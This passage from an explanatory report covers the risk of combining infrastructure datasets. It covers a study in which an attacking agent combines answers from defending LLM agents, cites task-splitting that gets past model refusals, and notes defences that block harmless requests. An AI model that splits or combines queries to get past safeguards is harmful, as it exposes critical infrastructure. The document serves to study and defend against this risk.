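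Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with 119 invented scenarios. Each defending agent held a small table. For example, one table might link customer numbers to names, another customer numbers to purchases, and a third products to health conditions. An attacking agent questioned the defenders one at a time, and each could answer or refuse. No single table contained the secret, so the attacker could get it only by combining answers. Other scenarios required the same kind of combination for a harmless purpose, so a defence that refused everything would do badly on them.

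The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan. The results therefore show whether the defenders would stop a well-planned attack, not how often an attacker would think of one. They compared six defences:

- *Own table:* the agent reasons step by step about its own data.
- *Sensitive list:* it also knows which combinations are sensitive.
- *History:* it also sees earlier questions.
- *Theory of mind:* it also estimates what the questioner already knows and may be trying to learn.
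- *Self-voting:* it uses the list and the history to judge each question several times, and refuses if any judgement is to refuse.
- *Consensus:* the agents pool their records of questions and answers and vote, and one vote to refuse is enough.

In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of harmful scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

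| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Sensitive list | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| History | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Consensus | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

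Seeing the earlier questions helped GPT-5 a great deal, Gemini a little and Qwen not at all. A record of past questions is useful only if a person or model can work out what the questions reveal together.

The stronger defences stopped most attacks but also made the agents less useful in several cases. Patil and colleagues also counted how often a defence both blocked a harmful scenario and allowed the matching harmless one. The best result was 61.8 per cent, for the consensus defence with Gemini. In almost four pairs out of ten, it allowed the harmful scenario, blocked the harmless one, or both. Newer models may do better, but a utility would need to test that on its own kind of data.

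All the stronger defences also relied on the list of sensitive combinations, so someone would first have to identify the facts to protect. Consensus has the further drawback of pooling answers as well as questions in one record, so anyone who stole that record would get the fragments already gathered.

A fixed rule such as a Chinese Wall doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so it would block the second question however innocent it sounded. But it covers only combinations that someone has foreseen, and it needs exemptions for legitimate work.

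Model suppliers can't easily solve this problem by making their models refuse. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Li got past such safeguards by splitting the task of identifying people into parts that each looked harmless. The parts of an infrastructure study also look harmless, because thousands of planners do the same work legitimately.

### Training data, logs and outside providers

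A company can *tune* a model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. According to research that Patil and colleagues review, this happens more with larger models and with passages that occur many times. A model tuned on a utility's substation drawings might therefore reveal details to people who have no access to the drawings. Deleting the drawings afterwards would not remove what the model had learned from them.

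The simplest safeguard is to keep restricted facts out of the training data and let the tool look them up, so that permission checks apply to each lookup. Removing duplicates from the training data makes the model less likely to recite it, and training with differential privacy limits what the model reveals about any one record. Neither method stops someone from combining several permitted answers.

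A company can also protect its real drawings by tuning a model on invented documents. Guo and colleagues trained their small models entirely on invented diagrams, which improved the reading of links from 46.1 to 91.6 per cent in one case. The benefit was smaller on diagrams from an outside, real-world collection, where the same model improved only from 49.8 to 53.2 per cent on network diagrams. Training on invented material may therefore not prepare a model very well for real drawings.

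Planning tools also keep copies of the data. Google's agent stores large intermediate datasets in a workspace outside the language model and passes them from one tool to the next. This is sensible engineering, but in Ostrey the workspace would contain the overlay. Chat histories and automatic summaries can hold the same facts in a few lines, and a summary from one project might reappear when a different user asks about another project.

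These copies need at least as much protection as the most sensitive source, and a date for deletion. However, early deletion also destroys the evidence of misuse, because a security officer cannot spot a suspicious series of questions once the log is gone. Keeping the questions longer than the answers is a reasonable compromise, although the questions alone can show what somebody was worried about.

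Sending documents to an outside AI provider creates yet more copies. Zhu and colleagues raise this concern about plant diagrams and suggest running open models in-house instead. How much accuracy that costs depends on the task:

| Task | Best model tested | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Matching sanctions records | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Answering questions about a single drawing | 93.3% | 60.4% |

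A utility could therefore match records in-house with almost no loss, but it would read drawings much less accurately. Running a model in-house also doesn't protect against the company's own staff or incorrectly set permissions.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Many people who accept all these risks still think AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Pendleton and colleagues list faster recognition of vulnerabilities in computer networks and industrial equipment among AI's visible benefits, but warn that companies are adopting AI faster than they can make it safe. The Energy Department already uses AI to model dependencies.

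Defenders probably have an advantage because operators have better data, and Google's results suggest that data and tools matter more than the language model.

Operators can also check the AI's results. Suppose that 10 of a country's 1,000 hospitals have Ostrey's problem. An AI tool working from public maps flags 9 of the 10, but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of the 59 flagged hospitals have the problem. The operators could check all 59 against their own records in a few days and repair the nine, while an outsider would have to investigate each one in person.

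But even an incomplete and partly wrong list is useful to an attacker. A hospital picked from the tool's list has about a 15 per cent chance of having the problem, compared with 1 per cent for one picked at random. The defenders have to fix every weakness, including the one the tool missed.

AI also seems to help more with finding problems than with designing repairs. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered more than 93 per cent of questions about existing bridge and tunnel drawings. When Zheng and colleagues asked it to adapt a drawing to new dimensions, it got only 48 per cent of the changed values right. It often identified which values had to change but miscalculated them. Many repairs, such as storing fuel at a hospital, are simpler than adapting a drawing. But AI can speed up only part of the work on a new power line.

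The defenders' better data is an advantage only if somebody can combine it. In Ostrey, none of the three organisations can see the whole chain, and a stranger with the public maps and a competent AI agent might see it first. That would become more likely if the valley's authorities stopped the organisations from sharing their detailed data with each other but left the public maps online.

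## How to assess the risk of a particular combination

A planning body can estimate much of a combined model's risk in eight steps before it builds or shares the model. Suppose Ostrey's county planners want to join the three published maps with the grid company's confidential list of the customers on each power line.

| Step | Ostrey's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose and the users | To choose a second power supply for the compressor; four engineers and two planners |
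| 2. List the sources and their labels | Three public maps; one confidential list, supplied under contract |
| 3. List the new links that joining creates | Mill feeds the compressor; Mill stands on ground that floods |
| 4. Establish the public baseline | An outsider can overlay the maps and infer both links |
| 5. Test what the model adds | It confirms the link to the compressor, and could do the same for other sites in the county |
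| 6. Weigh likely harm against benefit | An earlier repair against a small added chance of an attack |
| 7. Choose a release level | The full model for the six named users; the public maps stay as they are |
| 8. Set a date for review | In a year, or when the second supply is working |

### From the purpose to the links

The purpose determines which data the model needs. To choose a second supply for the compressor, the planners need data on substations, spare capacity and flood levels. They don't need hourly gas flows, or the names of customers on lines at the other end of the county. A layer is easiest to leave out before anyone joins it to the others. The Government of Canada's *Direction on the Security Categorization of Personal Information in the Aggregate* advises people who design systems for personal data to consult security and privacy specialists early, and that advice also suits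 infrastructure data. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, has recommended that OMB help agencies store data so that they can separate the sensitive part. That recommendation is about privacy and is still open, but storing infrastructure data this way would also let planners remove a map layer later.

Step 3 takes the most thought. The planners take the layers two at a time and write down, as a full sentence, anything they can learn from the pair but not from either layer alone. Ostrey's four layers make six pairs, and a model with twenty layers has 190. Checking these is manageable, unlike checking every pair in RAND's sample, because the planners look only at layers they intend to join. They then look for chains, because the hospital's problem appears only when several links are traced in sequence. Someone from each industry should take part, because a grid engineer may not know that the compressor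 is electric.

The finished list of links needs at least as much protection as the model because it is shorter, is in plain English, and identifies the weak points. Its title can also reveal a weakness. Under OMB's rules, the public federal catalogue includes descriptions of data that agencies withhold, so an agency would be unwise to give an entry a title such as "Hospitals that depend on one substation".

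### What two older procedures leave out

RAND proposed that officials first ask whether the information would be useful to an attacker and then whether it is unique, the same two tests RAND used in its own screening. It added a third test for information that is both useful and unique, in which officials weigh the security benefit of restricting the information against what the public would lose.

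A year later, the Federal Geographic Data Committee, a US interagency body for mapping, turned similar tests into a flow chart with fourteen boxes. Its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) drew on RAND's analysis and on a decision tree from an association of state mapping officials. An organisation first asks whether it created the data. If it didn't, it follows any instructions that came with the data and stops there. If it did, it starts a record of its decisions and tests the data for usefulness, uniqueness and the balance of costs and benefits. Data that passes all three tests needs a safeguard. The organisation then checks whether changing the data would make it safe, and restricts access only if that wouldn't work or if it lacks the authority to make changes. If nobody with authority will approve a restriction, the data stays open.

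| Step | RAND | Federal Geographic Data Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and users | Considers users when weighing costs | Considers users when weighing costs |
| Sources and labels | No separate step | Follow the originator's instructions |
| New links | Outside the study | Mentioned as a difficulty, without a method |
| Public baseline | Yes, for one source at a time | Yes, for one source at a time |
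| Test of what the model adds | Specialists' judgment | The originator's judgment |
| Harm against benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Release level | Several options | Change the data first, then restrict access |
| Date for review | None | Records the date of the decision, but sets none for review |

Suppose a solar developer downloads Ostrey's three public maps. The developer created none of them, so it reaches the second box of the flow chart and stops. The maps came with no instructions, and in that case the Federal Geographic Data Committee allows users to presume that no restrictions apply.

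The committee listed joined maps among the concerns that the guidelines do not address, and wrote that such data "may or may not be sensitive". It advised whoever makes a joined map to put it through the flow chart as a new dataset, and to ask the originators of any sensitive sources whether the result is sensitive. None of Ostrey's public maps has a label, so the developer would have no originator to ask.

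The flow chart is also inconclusive for the joined map. The map passes the usefulness test, because the committee counts a site's interdependencies with other systems as sensitive. But two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions on the uniqueness test. One could end the assessment with no safeguard, because everything on the map is available from open sources. The other could find the map unique, because the committee also tells officials to look for unique information, not just unique data, and no open source includes the fact that Mill feeds the compressor. If officials have already listed the new links, they can apply the test to each link and also ask how hard that link is to work out, which a yes-or-no question about availability doesn't capture.

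Both older procedures contain advice worth keeping. The committee warns that security advisers may overestimate the danger of a map and are unlikely to know how many other sources exist. RAND expected people on both sides to exaggerate, and wanted impartial senior officials to make the important decisions. The check on legal authority also belongs in step 7, because a county that cannot lawfully withhold a map has to decide whether it could accept publication before it makes the map.

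### Measuring what the model adds

For steps 4 and 5, the planning body needs a *test team*, a group that plays the part of a capable outsider. The team starts with public sources and makes a shortlist of the sites that might have a particular weakness. It then gets the combined model as well and tries to shorten the list. If *B* is the length of the shortlist from the public baseline and *M* is its length with the combined model added, then

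marginal information gain = log₂(*B*/*M*)

The unit is the bit, and each bit means that the list has halved.

Take an invented region with 200 sites, one of which depends on a single substation as Ostrey's hospital does. A team that starts with no data at all might get these results:

| Layers | Sites left | Gain over no data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 bits |
| Grid | 60 | 1.74 bits |
| Pipeline | 80 | 1.32 bits |
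| Grid and pipeline | 12 | 4.06 bits |
| Grid, pipeline and flood | 5 | 5.32 bits |

The grid and pipeline layers give 1.74 and 1.32 bits separately, which add up to 3.06, but together they give 4.06. The extra bit could come from matching compressors to power lines. Suppose 24 sites are on both the grid and pipeline shortlists. Anyone could find those 24 by comparing the two lists, without any matching. Matching compressors to power lines then halves the number of sites to 12, which accounts for the extra bit.

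But a real outsider already has some data. If public sources already leave only 15 sites, the combined model adds log₂(15/5) = 1.58 bits. An assessor who reported 5.32 bits would be including 3.74 bits that the outsider already had. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) contains the same warning about a set of anonymised web searches.

#### What the measure assumes

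Above all, the measure assumes that no shortlist omits a true site. If a team wrongly crosses off the vulnerable hospital and keeps five that are not vulnerable, it has learned nothing useful, but the formula still gives 5.32 bits. One remedy is to have the team rank all 200 sites instead of cutting a list. The assessor, who knows the answer, then uses the position of the lowest-ranked true site as the length of the shortlist.

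The formula also treats every site on a shortlist as equally likely. Suppose 16 sites are left, and the team gives one of them a 50 per cent chance of being the right one and splits the rest equally among the other 15. If all 16 were equally likely, a guess would be right one time in 16, but the team's best guess would be right half the time. The usual measure of uncertainty, *Shannon entropy*, averages over all the sites and comes to about 2.95 bits, as if the team were choosing among nearly eight equally likely sites. Geoffrey Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that measures based on this average give poor guarantees against an attacker who makes a single guess. When the odds are uneven, it is better to compare the best guess's chance of being right with the model and without it. If all the sites on each list are equally likely, this gives the same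 answer as log₂(*B*/*M*).

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes a version of the measure for outsiders who can make several guesses. In the invented region, an outsider with time to check five sites has a one in three chance of finding the right one from the public shortlist of 15. With the model, that outsider is certain to find it. An outsider with time to check 15 sites would succeed either way, so the model only saves time.

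Both shortlists must also start from the same 200 sites and reflect similar effort. If the baseline team stops after an hour, its list will still be long, and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

#### Why it ignores the size of the harm

Narrowing a list of 200 hospitals to five gives 5.32 bits, the same as narrowing a list of 200 bus shelters to five. The measure leaves out harm because a test team can count sites but can't observe what would happen after an attack, or whether anyone wants to carry one out. People can check those judgments more easily if they stay separate.

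The formula can include harm. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) uses *gain functions*, which assign a value to each action an adversary might take, depending on what the secret is. An assessor could value each site by the damage its failure would do. The result would then depend heavily on the assessor's guesses about what attackers want, and a reader who saw only the final figure couldn't tell how much those guesses had affected it.

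The same number of bits can also represent very different savings in work. Going from 200 sites to 100 is one bit, and so is going from two to one. If one site is weak and an outsider visits them in random order, the average number of visits falls from about 100 to about 50 in the first case, and from 1.5 to 1 in the second. Going from 15 sites to five cuts the average from eight to three. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026), a paper on what people reveal about themselves online, measures vulnerability by the number of people who still fit the public facts. An infrastructure assessor should report *B* and *M* along with the bits.

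### A controlled test

Using two teams is fairer than having one team try the public sources first and the model second, because a single team would have had practice by the time it saw the model. The two teams are matched for size, skill and working hours, and the assessor randomly chooses which team gets the combined model. Both teams get the same public sources and look for the same kind of weakness in the same network.

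An assessor who invents a network knows where all its weak points are, and nobody comes to harm if the results leak. But an invented region has no public records to serve as a baseline, so somebody has to write the planning applications, company maps and news stories that an outsider would search. The more they write, the less the model will seem to add.

An assessment that uses a protected copy of a real network has a real baseline, but it also produces a list of real weak points, and the team's web searches and questions to AI tools can leave records with outside companies. A planning body could reasonably practise on invented networks and use a real one only when an important decision depends on the result.

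Planners can borrow much of the design from *human uplift studies*, which measure how much AI helps people with tasks, including dangerous ones. In safety research, the comparison group usually works without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a set of reporting standards, notes that this is hard to arrange, because search engines now include AI and participants can use a chatbot after hours. In an infrastructure test, both teams should have AI tools, since real outsiders have them. The assessor has to withhold only the combined model from the baseline team.

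The tools should also stay the same throughout the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version of the AI model, because an update mid-study could change the result. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such studies. The solutions these people are trying include standard libraries of tasks. A shared library of invented networks would let planning bodies in different places compare their results.

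The assessor scores both time and accuracy. Suppose that an invented network has 200 sites, four of them weak, and that each team ranks them all:

| Score | Public sources only | Public sources and combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a final ranking | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| Weak sites in the top ten | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Position of the lowest-ranked weak site | 36 | 6 |

The gain is log₂(36/6) = 2.58 bits, and the model also saves 25 hours. Time saved needs a separate score because a patient baseline team might also have reached position 6, and the gain would then be zero bits even though the model had done most of a week's work in an afternoon.

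With only two teams, the difference might come from the people and not the model. The assessor can reduce this problem by giving both teams a second invented network and swapping which team has the model. Testing more pairs of teams also helps. If the model made no difference, the team that had it would win about half the time, and the chance of it winning in all eight of eight pairs would be 1 in 256, or about 0.4 per cent. That result would just meet the 0.5 per cent threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for a new claim about cause and effect.

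Few county planning offices can pay for sixteen teams, but a smaller test is still worth running if observers record how the teams reach their answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats understanding how AI help works as the main aim of such studies, although it also notes that larger studies are more likely to capture the important interactions. In Ostrey, if observers recorded that the team found the weak point only after opening the customer list, the planners could restrict only that list.

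### Removing one layer at a time

Observers' notes suggest which layer matters most, and the assessor can check by repeating the test with one layer missing each time. Each run needs a fresh team or a fresh network, because people who have seen the full model already know the answer. In the invented region with 200 sites, the shortlists might look like this:

| Layer removed | Sites left, model only | Sites left, model and public sources |
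|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Flood | 12 | 5 |
| Pipeline | 40 | 13 |
| Grid | 50 | 6 |

If the team has only the model, the grid layer seems the most important, since removing it leaves 50 sites. If the team also has public sources, removing the grid layer leaves six sites instead of five, so an outsider can evidently get most of that layer's information elsewhere, perhaps from the grid company's website. With the same public sources, removing the pipeline layer leaves 13 sites, which takes away 1.38 of the 1.58 bits that the model adds to the public baseline.

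The planners should therefore concentrate on the pipeline layer. If they had tested the model without public sources, they would have restricted the grid layer. That would have somewhat inconvenienced everybody who needs the layer and had almost no effect on an outsider.

This method misses information that two layers share. If the pipeline layer and a maintenance log both show which line feeds the compressor, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. The assessor also has to try removing them together. Ten layers make 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with pairs that reveal the same link on the list from step 3.

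### Weighing harm against benefit

To weigh the harm, the planners need to know how likely an attack is, and nobody has a reliable estimate. They can instead calculate how much added risk would change their decision. With the invented figures for Ostrey, each year without a second supply for the compressor costs about $490,000, and a blackout costs $50 million. If the model lets the six users get the supply built a year sooner, sharing it with them is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a blackout by about one percentage point or more. That increase is as large as the yearly chance of a long failure at Mill, and it is hard to see how six vetted people could add that much risk.

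Publishing the model is a separate decision. The earlier repair doesn't count in its favour, because the six users can deliver it without publication. The planners should compare only the added benefit of publishing, such as pressure from residents to do the work, with the added risk. If they compare publication with having no model at all, publication will look better than it is.

The benefits are also hard to measure. RAND found little research on the value of public access to maps, but it cited an international study of 50 to 60 organisations that used digital mapping. Those that used it only to produce maps roughly broke even, while those that shared the data got back about four times what they spent. Many people who benefit from shared data work elsewhere, so a planning body that consults only its own staff will underestimate the benefit. OMB tells federal agencies to give particular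 weight to public comments that name a specific use for a dataset and explain why it serves the public interest. It also gives them this rule for deciding what to publish: "In case of doubt, openness should prevail."

### Choosing a release level

The Federal Geographic Data Committee prefers the lightest safeguard that works. Its examples range from public access with conditions on use, to access only for other agencies or emergency services, to keeping the map inside the organisation. Organisations should try changing the data first, then repeat the same tests on the changed version. For a combined model, this means the test team draws up a new shortlist, because a reduced map that looks vague to its makers may still leave only a few candidate sites.

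The way an area's boundaries are drawn can change its measured disclosure risk. *Disclosure risk in a geo-spatial setting* (de Wolf, 2026) uses a measure of risk that falls as an area contains more units, such as households or businesses. In one example, replacing a square with a hexagon of the same size lowers the risk from 1/3 to 1/4. Moving an area slightly can also change the risk. A planning body should therefore count the sites in every area it publishes rather than assume that areas of equal size give equal protection.

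Uneven changes to the data can also attract attention. If the planners blur only the five most critical substations, anyone viewing the data can see which ones they are. The committee makes this point about aerial photographs, and it also tells organisations not to put false information in their data.

The committee warns organisations to make sure that giving data to selected recipients doesn't let other people demand it under public records laws. Ostrey's planners should settle this question with the county's lawyers before they send the model to anyone.

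### Setting a date for review

Any result applies only to the sources, tools and teams in the test. The Federal Geographic Data Committee recognised that decisions about sensitive data would change as people learned more about the risks and found other ways to get the information, but it let each organisation choose when to review its decisions. The committee promised to review its own guidelines within five years. Its *FGDC Guidelines* page still lists the version from June 2005.

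A new public dataset can change the result in either direction. If it lets outsiders cut their own shortlist from 15 sites to the same five, the combined model no longer adds anything, and there is little reason to restrict it. But if the planners have already published the model and a new dataset cuts the five sites to one, outsiders gain another 2.32 bits that no test measured, and the planners can't take the model back. To prepare for this, planners can run the test before publishing with an invented version of a likely future release, such as a live map of power cuts.

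The same uncertainty applies to private information that already exists. A test team doesn't know what a retired pipeline engineer remembers or what a company has bought from a data broker. Someone with that knowledge might gain nothing from the model, or the model might supply the only information they lack. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* points out more generally that a fact has no fixed level of risk, because the risk depends on what other information is available. An assessor can report a gain of 1.58 bits over particular sources on a particular date, but can't truthfully say that the model is safe.

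OMB requires agencies to reassess de-identified personal data before every new release. The same rule would suit combined models, but they also need a fixed review date, because the next release may come from a neighbouring organisation that doesn't know the model exists. The planners should review the model sooner if they add a layer, if a much better AI tool appears, or if someone repairs the weak point.
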